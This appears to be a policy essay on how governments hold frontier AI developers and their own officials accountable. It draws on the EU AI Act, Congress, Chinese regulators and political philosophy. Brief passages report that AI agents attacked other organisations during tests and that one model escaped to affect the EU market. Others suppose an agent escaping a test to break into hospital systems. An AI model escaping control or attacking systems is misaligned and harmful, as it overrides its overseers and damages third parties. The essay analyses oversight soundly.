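On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarises it in Arnold &amp; Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026). The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, including hacking, during training and use;
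- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The Accord is one page long and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January deadline.

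The signatories had reasons to please the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened a signatory, and the commitments resemble ordinary corporate risk management. The greater worry is that the Accord requires too little, since each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor. A promise is normally owed to the person who received it, and that person can also waive it. The companies made their promises to the President, and members of the public have no way to enforce them.

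Arnold & Porter warns that the Accord could still acquire legal effects. A company that publicly claims to follow it but doesn't could face an FTC case for deception, or a securities case if it misleads investors. Government buyers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts could come to treat them as the standard of care. The Accord also applies its recommendations to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". A small developer might therefore be judged by a standard it had no say in, which six much larger companies agreed on with the President.

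### What companies prefer

Informal agreements save time and legal fees, and companies often prefer them. OpenAI waited about twelve days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, much less than a lawsuit would have taken. Nvidia would rather keep 85 percent of its revenue from a sale than lose the sale. Informality can also make companies more candid. An engineer who has found a serious weakness is more likely to call an agency that will help fix it than one that will respond first with a fine.

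These are good reasons to let officials and companies talk, and a rule that forced every conversation into a formal proceeding would probably make AI less safe. But people can speak candidly under public rules. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and aviation regulators usually waive penalties for those who do. The terms of the scheme are public and the same for every pilot.

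A company's consent also covers only its own interests. Nvidia can give up its own money, but it cannot consent on behalf of Americans whom the chips might endanger. Similarly, if OpenAI agrees to delay a launch, its rivals still have an interest in knowing why another firm became a trusted partner.

American competition law already deals with this problem. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case by consent decree, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires it to publish and explain the proposed terms and take comments for 60 days. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Judges rarely reject these settlements, and the companies still avoid a trial. An urgent AI agreement could take effect at once and go through similar steps afterwards, so that competitors and customers would at least learn what the government asked for and what it gave in return.

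## Accountability: who can demand answers and impose consequences

If the government had to publish its agreements with AI companies, outsiders would know what each side had promised. But they could not make an official explain why he wanted those terms, and an official who had asked for something improper could ignore their criticism. Officials would also have to be accountable to someone with the power to demand explanations and punish improper requests.

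### What accountability requires

The Dutch scholar of public administration Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is usually an official or an organisation. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The relationship counts as accountability if:

- the actor has a duty, formal or informal, to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
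- the forum can question the actor;
- the forum can pass judgment on the conduct;
- the actor may face consequences.

Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many effective forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman who finds that an agency treated someone badly often gets the decision changed, despite having no power to order it. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to deal with the minister. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information.

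Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. If Lutnick had posted his June letter to Anthropic online the evening he sent it, everybody could have read it, but he would still have had no duty to answer their questions. An order controls what someone does, but it is not a form of accountability either, because accountability means having to give reasons for past conduct.

Bovens lists courts as one of five kinds of forum, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. He thinks legal accountability is the least ambiguous because judges apply detailed standards. But a court needs a plaintiff and a legal question. After the software company Legion dropped its lawsuit, no judge was left to ask about the June order, but a congressional committee could still ask Lutnick why he had picked those two models.

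A political forum can also examine conduct that breaks no clear rule. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned while the board investigated reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to do so, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A judge may have had nothing to review, because nobody issued an order. But Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked "Who in our government weighed in? What did they tell the board?" in a post collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

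A regulator can hold an AI company thoroughly accountable, and perhaps keep it honest, while answering to nobody itself. To judge whether control over AI companies is legitimate, we therefore need to know who can question the officials as well as who can question the company.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 through its AI Office. Before that, it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in May, but Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos.

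The AI Office can now send a developer a binding request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

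Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the limit would be €600 million.

The developer has a right to be heard at each serious step. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before restricting a model, though in an urgent case it can restrict the model first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a reply.

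The Commission already works this way under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms. After it provisionally found that Meta had failed to control scam advertisements, Meta could examine the investigation file and respond in writing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. A developer has about two months to challenge an adverse decision in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

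The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

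On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Penalties cannot make a company explain events it has not noticed, so in this field a duty to explain has to include a duty to keep records.

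In early December the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ, in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. Some outlets had already described a request for information as an investigation in October, but such a request is only a preliminary step. The Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction under these rules.

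The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with the platform Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, but the Act's text supports it only loosely. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company chose to run than an escape. The Commission has a stronger case over models that the companies were already selling in Europe.

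### Who questions the Commission

Critics of the EU system can point out that the Commission helps write the guidance on what the Act means, investigates companies under that guidance, decides whether they broke the law and sets the fine. Officials who have spent two years building a case may find it hard to admit that it is weak. In the testing dispute, the Commission would be applying its own contested reading of the Act to companies it has publicly criticised. Because Virkkunen's portfolio also includes "technological sovereignty", or reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology, American companies have reason to wonder about her motives.

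Court review is European law's answer to the first complaint. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a competition authority to both investigate and fine a company because a court could then re-examine the whole decision, including the fine. The EU's courts have this power over fines under the AI Act. Such review protects companies well against a wrongful fine, but less well against a withdrawal order that keeps a model out of Europe until it is obsolete. The developer could ask the court to suspend the order, but would have to show that waiting for a ruling would cause serious and irreparable harm.

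The European Parliament provides political accountability. Its members can question commissioners, hold hearings and refuse to approve the Commission's accounts. They can also dismiss the Commission, but only as a whole and only with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Parliament has never done this. It came closest in 1999, when Jacques Santer's Commission resigned after independent experts reported mismanagement, some of it involving Commissioner Edith Cresson, whose case Bovens also discusses.

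Dismissing all 27 commissioners is too drastic a response to one bad AI decision, so Parliament usually influences the Commission through questions and publicity. It would help if the Commission separated the staff who investigate a developer from those who decide the case, as some national regulators do.

Other critics think the Commission is too cautious. Under the Digital Services Act it has opened more than a dozen cases since April 2023 and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it would rather improve services than collect fines. Both points are fair, though slow cases would do more harm with AI models than with social networks.

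### Congress after the November 2026 elections

In the United States, Congress is the main political forum for holding the executive to account. Four members sent Lutnick twelve questions about the June order, but officials have no general legal duty to answer a letter from individual members. A committee subpoena does create a legal duty to produce documents or testify, but the majority party controls the committees.

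In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. They take control on 3 January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects them to examine how the Commerce Department decided on chip exports, whether political or industry pressure influenced those decisions, and how the Pentagon's relationships with frontier developers affected its purchases.

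Lawmakers' statements have mostly been about Nvidia. In a statement collected by Hendrix and Jackson, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised an investigation of the company and of "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce". House Democrats have started investigating whether Nvidia shares associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in its separate investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of helping send restricted chips to China.

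Jeffries announced his judgment before hearing the evidence, which a court would not allow. Political forums often do this, which makes their conclusions less reliable. Their questions can still be useful, because the answers are usually public and anyone can compare them with the documents. Oversight sometimes crosses party lines. On 19 November a Republican committee chairman, Brian Mast, released records showing that his own party's administration had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

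Committees may have trouble finding the right person to question, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Several people reportedly contributed to the June order, and the fullest public account of it came from a former adviser. A committee could make the most senior official answer for everyone below him, which is simple but may punish him for someone else's mistake. It could instead judge each person by what he did, which is fairer but takes much longer. Because Lutnick signed the letter, a committee could reasonably start with him.

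Making officials comply is the larger difficulty. When an official defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it declined to do so for attorneys general of both parties in 2012, 2019 and 2024. Congress can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after the President he served had left office.

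Congress can also use its control over public money. It could bar the Commerce Department from spending money to enforce an export letter against an AI model unless the department publishes its reasons within 30 days. This would require a law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature. The threat still has force because agencies cannot operate without annual funding.

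Inspectors general work inside agencies, can obtain their agency's records and report their findings to Congress. Their independence depends on presidents respecting it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns that investigators may turn to companies if officials resist, and notes that private parties run a greater risk when they refuse. An AI company could then spend months explaining a government decision. A committee could learn from OpenAI's emails what officials asked for before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but only the officials know why they asked.

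Congressional committees have good reason to question developers about their conduct, and have begun to do so. House Democrats asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* For now, this is only a request. The companies also have allies in Congress. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts* describes conflict-of-interest complaints about one member of a Democratic AI panel, Josh Gottheimer, a former Microsoft executive who owns millions of dollars of its stock. He said an independent manager controls his investments.

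### China's regulators

China has binding, published rules for AI services. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI and invited comments. The final version, which took effect that August, was milder. For example, the draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final rules they must only take effective steps to improve its quality. A company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the regulator publishes lists of registered services. Chinese developers therefore knew in 2023 that they needed approval before launch, whereas Anthropic learned that it needed a licence in June 2026, three days after a launch.

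The rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine state power. Those phrases are broad enough to cover almost any criticism of the government.

China's best-known action against a technology company shows the strengths and weaknesses of its system. In autumn 2020 Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares, the largest offering to date. It had arranged around 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. On 2 November four agencies summoned him and published draft rules that would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of each joint loan. The Shanghai exchange suspended the share sale the next day. In April 2021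 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank.

The best defence of the regulators is that they were right about the risk and acted before ordinary investors bought shares at a price that ignored the coming rules. Few Western regulators would have moved so quickly against such a large company. The Chinese regulators also gave sensible public reasons based on financial stability. But nobody independent could find out whether they would have stopped the sale if Ma had kept quiet. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally made the decision, and no Chinese committee or court could question him about it.

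Ant did not sue, although Chinese law has let companies take agencies to court since 1990 and they occasionally do. Yutai, a fish-feed maker in Hainan, persuaded a local court in 2017 to cancel a small competition fine, but a higher court restored the fine and the Supreme People's Court refused to reopen the case.

Large Chinese companies almost never challenge national agencies in court. In *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), the legal scholar Angela Zhang explains that agencies have wide discretion over penalties and can hurt a company through publicity, so companies expect to do better by cooperating. Anthropic's silence about Legion's lawsuit suggests that American companies sometimes reason the same way. Unlike most large Chinese companies, though, Anthropic had sued a national agency, the Pentagon, three months earlier and won an injunction.

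Chinese regulators are accountable in Bovens's sense because their superiors in the government and the Communist Party can question them and end their careers. Party discipline can be harsh. Zhou Jiangyong, the party secretary of Hangzhou, where Ant is based, came under investigation in 2021 and received a suspended death sentence in 2023 for taking bribes. But the people at the top of this system answer to nobody outside it, and neither companies nor the public can start an inquiry.

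Regulators also behave differently when they answer only to their superiors. Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that agencies became too aggressive when China's leaders signalled that they wanted to rein in technology companies, then eased off once the leaders worried about the economy. Each agency had good reason to follow what its superiors wanted but little reason to ask whether a measure was fair to the company.

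| Who must answer | Forum | Information | Judgment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer in the EU | European Commission | Binding requests and model evaluations | Preliminary findings, reply, decision | Fines; restriction or recall of the model |
| European Commission | EU courts and Parliament | Case file; questions and hearings | Court ruling; parliamentary vote | Annulled decision; dismissal of all commissioners |
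| AI developer in the US | Committees of Congress | Subpoenaed records and sworn testimony | Public hearings and reports | Bad publicity, contempt, new laws |
| US executive agencies | Congress and inspectors general | The same records, though officials may resist | Hearings, audits and reports | Loss of funds, new laws, impeachment |
| AI developer in China | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Registration and security assessment | Approval or refusal | Warnings, fines, suspension of the service |
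| Chinese agencies | Government and party superiors; courts in principle | Internal reports | Mostly secret | Reversed policy, dismissal, prison |

The EU gives companies the clearest procedure, and China's regulators can act fastest. American officials face hostile questions from the widest range of people, but can often avoid answering for a year or two.

### Auditors between the state and the company

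A forum is of little use if it cannot understand the answers it receives, and few legislators can evaluate a frontier model. Illinois, through SB 315, and California, through acts passed in 2026, have brought in independent auditors as intermediaries between the state and the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. National Law Review expects state laws to remain the standard companies must meet, with the new Congress unlikely to override them.

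A federal bill could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Under her proposal, someone would have to decide which law is weaker when, for example, a state requires more frequent audits but lets the developer choose the auditor.

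An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

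Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its testers, so AI auditors will make more honest mistakes than pollution auditors and can more easily hide false reporting. This makes it more important that auditors' pay not depend on the companies they audit. A state could charge every developer a fee to fund the audits, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

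American financial auditing went through a similar change. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to their audit clients. The board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which answers to Congress. Any body in such a chain can fail, but an AI developer would have to influence several of them to escape consequences for serious misconduct.

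Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 that government agencies or licensed independent organisations should test models, and that outside assessors should work inside companies with access similar to an employee's (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Amodei is proposing how his own company should be supervised, though he asks for more scrutiny than the law now requires. Assessors who work inside a company would see much more than visitors, but they may also come to think like their colleagues. A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that bank supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched.

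Another proposal is a body independent of both companies and governments. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, offers the Board as an imperfect model. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the Board's only funder. The article suggests an industry-wide fund, which would end the reliance on a single funder but would not settle who could dismiss members who did their job badly.

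### Whether many forums cause delay and blame-avoidance

Bovens also describes a problem of many eyes, which AI developers share, in which an institution answers to several forums with different standards. Suppose one of a developer's agents escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers. House Democrats want a report within 48 hours. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and California's is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. The EU's code of practice calls for a report within days. The engineers who understand the escape best would have to help write these reports while still trying to contain it.

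For officials, the greater danger is that they will try to protect themselves from blame. If a regulator approves a model that later helps attackers shut down a power station, every forum will ask why, but hardly anyone will notice if she refuses one that would have helped hospitals find weaknesses in their software. With enough committees watching, she may refuse whenever she has doubts, or ask for another study so that someone else has to decide.

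Evidence from psychology suggests that the effect of accountability on decisions depends on what the forum asks about. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of experiments found that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Having to justify how they reached a decision helped more than having to justify how it turned out. People who expected to defend a choice they had already made tended to stick to it and look for excuses.

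A committee that wants good decisions should therefore ask a regulator what evidence she had and which alternatives she considered, and also about models she kept off the market. It should be slower to punish her for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The promises of subpoenas after the November elections do not suggest that Congress will show that restraint. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that several committee leaders were lobbying against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

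Several forums can also make up for each other's failures. The Commission had its own reporting system but still learned of some incidents from journalists. A single forum is also easier to capture or intimidate, as the dismissal of the inspectors general showed. Much of the burden of answering to several forums comes from duplicated paperwork, which regulators could reduce by accepting one incident report in a common format. Regulators would still disagree about some models, and a developer that satisfied its auditor in Illinois might have to withdraw the same model in Europe.

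## Public justification: which reasons must be given, and to whom

Public justification requires reasons that the people subject to a power could examine and accept. An official who has to answer to a court or a committee will give it reasons, but those reasons may not justify anything. Even the gunman in Hart's example of a bank robbery could explain why he wanted the money. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how good the reasons must be to count as public justification, and about who is entitled to them.

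### Three standards for a justification

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, held that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A state that does this by terrorising people has only replaced one danger with another. Any state must therefore justify its power to everyone over whom it claims authority, and its ability to force them to obey is not a justification. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

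The demand does not arise between open enemies. His example was ancient Sparta, which enslaved a population called the Helots. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots whenever they took office. The Spartans openly treated the Helots as enemies and claimed no authority over them, so a Helot revolt was one side in a war fighting back. A state that tells people they would be wrong to resist is claiming authority as well as greater strength, so it owes them a reason. It fails the demand if it counts a group as its subjects but barely protects them from its officials or from other people.

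People's acceptance of a justification for coercion does not count if the coercion itself produced that acceptance. Williams called this the critical theory principle. Research in China shows how hard it is to apply. Carter, Carter and Schick (*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, 2024) found that more than 90 percent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did when the method concealed each person's answer. Support that people fake out of fear doesn't count. It is harder to judge sincere support for a party that has controlled people's schools and newspapers all their lives, and Williams admitted that deciding what coercion has "produced" is the difficult part.

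Williams wanted to derive his demand from the idea of ruling people, rather than from a moral theory that a government could reject. Critics think he relied on moral claims anyway, but Hall (2015) disputes this in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the critical theory principle in particular fits badly with Williams's aim.

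The demand is also fairly easy to meet. It depends on what people in a particular time and place can recognise as authority, so a king's divine right might once have met it but would not today. Williams thought some non-liberal states had been legitimate, and that perhaps some still were. He had in mind harms like torture, humiliation and death. A company that loses an export licence suffers nothing comparable, so a state could meet the demand and still treat the company badly.

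John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is fully proper only when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. He thought that people who reason freely will always disagree about religion and how to live, through no fault of their own, so it would be wrong to base the constitution on one group's view.

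He derived the idea of public reason from this. When basic rights or the structure of government are at stake, officials should argue from political values that citizens share and from facts they can all accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this excludes religious doctrine, and even elaborate economic theories if experts dispute them. Anyone can follow a report that a company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, but a forecast of when AI will escape human control would be harder to justify this way, because it depends on assumptions that experts dispute.

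Rawls did not apply this standard to every government decision. An order to one AI company would usually satisfy his principle if officials issued it lawfully under an acceptable constitution, even if they explained it poorly.

The South African lawyer Etienne Mureinik was concerned with that kind of everyday decision. In *A Bridge to Where?* (1994), he described his country's new constitution as a bridge away from apartheid, under which people had obeyed the government because they feared it. He wanted the bridge to lead to a culture of justification, "in which every exercise of power is expected to be justified". South African law now applies this idea to administrative decisions. Someone whose rights a decision has harmed can ask for written reasons, and the official has 90 days to supply them. If he does not give adequate reasons, a court will normally presume that he had none.

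A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. Even if free and equal citizens could all endorse the American Constitution, Lutnick was able to send his June letter under it without saying why the restrictions were necessary. A one-party state could give careful reasons for every order while denying its citizens any chance to reject the constitution. Mureinik's standard is the most useful to an AI company that has just received an order, because it applies to the order itself.

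### What officials owe the public

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern should explain their decisions, and his argument does not depend on any country's constitution. He writes about governments and companies that use AI systems to govern people, but most of the argument applies to any governing power.

Citizens who authorise a government permit it to do things that would otherwise be wrong, as an owner does when she lends a neighbour her car. Their permission means little if they cannot find out what they have permitted, and they can hardly withdraw it if they never learn that it has been abused. Lazar therefore concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials were entitled to their power and whether they are using it properly.

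Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks a hundred residents as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper you did not drop. Lazar argues that because you cannot check that she is a constable, the town has failed to give her any authority over you. An AI company that gets a call from an unfamiliar official is in a similar position. Its customers are worse off because they do not know that anyone called.

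Lazar thinks officials owe explanations to the people a decision affects, but above all to the whole political community that authorised them. Suppose an agency ignores the required procedure when it orders a dangerous model offline. The developer may have little to complain about, because the model had to be taken offline anyway. Other citizens still have a complaint, since officials used power on their behalf in a way they never authorised. A private explanation to the company is therefore not enough. The agency need not publish an explanation of every decision, but it must be able to give one when the public or its representatives ask.

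One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a more effective drug over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that we can test drugs in trials, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. Safety orders are much harder to test. If an agency withdraws a model, nobody will see the attacks the model would have made possible, so the agency cannot point to its results as a drug company can.

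The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the public can be unable to judge a decision even when the procedure was correct and the technical account was complete. Her best example is from 2020, when the British government cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict the grades. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

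The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. People could have learned from a list of its variables that school size mattered, but not whether it should have. They could judge the system once the government explained that it had wanted to keep grades in line with earlier years, and how that aim led to these results. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

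Pamuk therefore asks for a "system-level justification". Officials would explain what a decision system is designed to achieve, which mistakes they are most willing to risk, and who gains and loses. For the voluntary review of AI models, they would have to say whether small developers wait longer than large ones, and how they weigh the attacks they prevent against the harm to hospitals that lose a tool for finding flaws in their software.

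She is also wary of explanations that only tell people what to change. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorism, and within about six weeks there were reports of 1,400 revoked visas. The students did not see the evidence against them. If the department had told one of them that deleting two phrases would have saved her visa, other students would have known how to avoid trouble, but they would also have started censoring themselves to satisfy a rule that nobody had defended. AI companies often receive this kind of explanation too, when an agency tells them which filter to fix before they can sell a model again. The company can resume sales sooner, but it still has to guess what the agency will want next time.

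A justification of the whole system is not much use to someone the system has treated wrongly. If an agency mixes up two models with similar names, the developer of the harmless one needs to see the evidence about its own model. Officials will sometimes say this evidence is secret.

### Reasons too dangerous to publish

Suppose a government laboratory discovers that a forty-word prompt makes a popular model write a working attack on the controllers in thousands of water pumps. The manufacturer needs two months to fix the controllers, and an agency suspends the model. If the agency publishes its full reasons, attackers will learn which pumps are vulnerable and which prompt to try on other models.

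The agency can safely tell the developer almost everything, and the developer needs the details to repair its model. Terrorism cases are harder because the person who wants to see the evidence may be the one who would misuse it. If the information came from, say, a spy inside a foreign hacking group, the agency would have to keep it secret from the developer too.

A government that must keep the facts of a case secret can still publish the rule in advance. For example, a law could let the agency suspend a model for 60 days if the model produces working attacks on essential services and no available filter stops it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep something secret only if the public has been able to debate the decision to keep it secret. Publishing the rule lets citizens have that debate before anyone finds a flaw in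 a model, but they still cannot tell whether the agency applied the rule honestly in a particular case.

Another answer is to give the affected party a summary of the evidence. European courts worked out what such a summary needs in two cases about Yassin Kadi. A United Nations committee put him on its list of suspected terrorist supporters in October 2001, and the EU then froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him, because nobody had told him what the evidence was or given him a chance to respond.

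The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and put him back on the list. One of the reasons was that people may have met at a Sarajevo bank in which he held shares to plan an attack. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It found most of the reasons specific enough for him to answer, but he had denied them and nobody had given the judges any evidence that they were true. A summary must therefore be detailed enough to dispute, and the authorities must be able to support it with evidence if someone does.

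The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), following a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights. AF was under a control order, which could confine a terrorism suspect to his home for much of the day without a criminal charge. The judges held that the government had to tell him enough about the allegations for him to instruct his lawyers effectively, though it could keep its sources and the details secret. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp in a particular month could offer evidence that he was somewhere else, but he could not do this if he were told only that he had "links to extremists".

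Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the European ruling, which he thought was wrong. He believed a trial can be fair without this disclosure if nothing the suspect could say would make a difference. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in September 2026 when it called the lack of a hearing for Anthropic harmless. Lord Phillips answered that judges can rarely be sure a suspect's answer would make no difference, and that a suspect's family and friends will resent a punishment nobody explains to them.

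A summary lets the affected party correct mistakes, but the public may never see it. Having to provide one can also force the government to choose between keeping its evidence secret and keeping its order in force. After the ruling, the Home Secretary revoked the control orders on AF and another man rather than disclose more. Critics will object that this freed two possibly dangerous men, and defenders will reply that the government had no right to confine people on grounds it would not tell them.

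A security-cleared advocate can test evidence that is too sensitive even to summarise. Britain introduced such lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997. They read the secret evidence and argue for the affected person, but after reading it they normally cannot discuss the case with that person. An advocate may notice that an intelligence report relies on a single unreliable source, but is less likely to notice that it describes a version of the model that has already been replaced, because only the developer's engineers would know that.

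AI companies have an advantage here because some of their staff hold security clearances. In the water-pump case, a cleared engineer could repeat the laboratory's test. The developer would learn far more from this than from an outside lawyer, but the public would learn nothing. To fill that gap, Lazar suggests that officials explain secret decisions to elected representatives in a secure setting, as he thinks armed forces should do when they use AI against an enemy. The rest of the public would have to trust the representatives, who may depend on the agency's experts to understand what they hear.

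The last answer is to publish everything after a fixed delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The US Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Delayed disclosure eventually lets the public see the actual evidence, and officials who expect this have a reason to be careful. But it comes too late for a company whose model has become obsolete or whose customers have left. Officials can also keep extending the delay unless someone else has to approve the extensions. For the water pumps, the agency could publish its reasons once the controllers were fixed or after six months, whichever came first, and only a judge could extend that limit.

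A government could use several of these methods for the same order. Published rules and delayed disclosure mainly serve the public, while summaries and advocates mainly serve the company.

### People with no vote

The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from people because they were not American. If officials owe explanations only to the political community that authorised them, they owed none to a Brazilian hospital that lost access. At most, they owed one to Americans, many of whom might not have been interested in what happened to the hospital.

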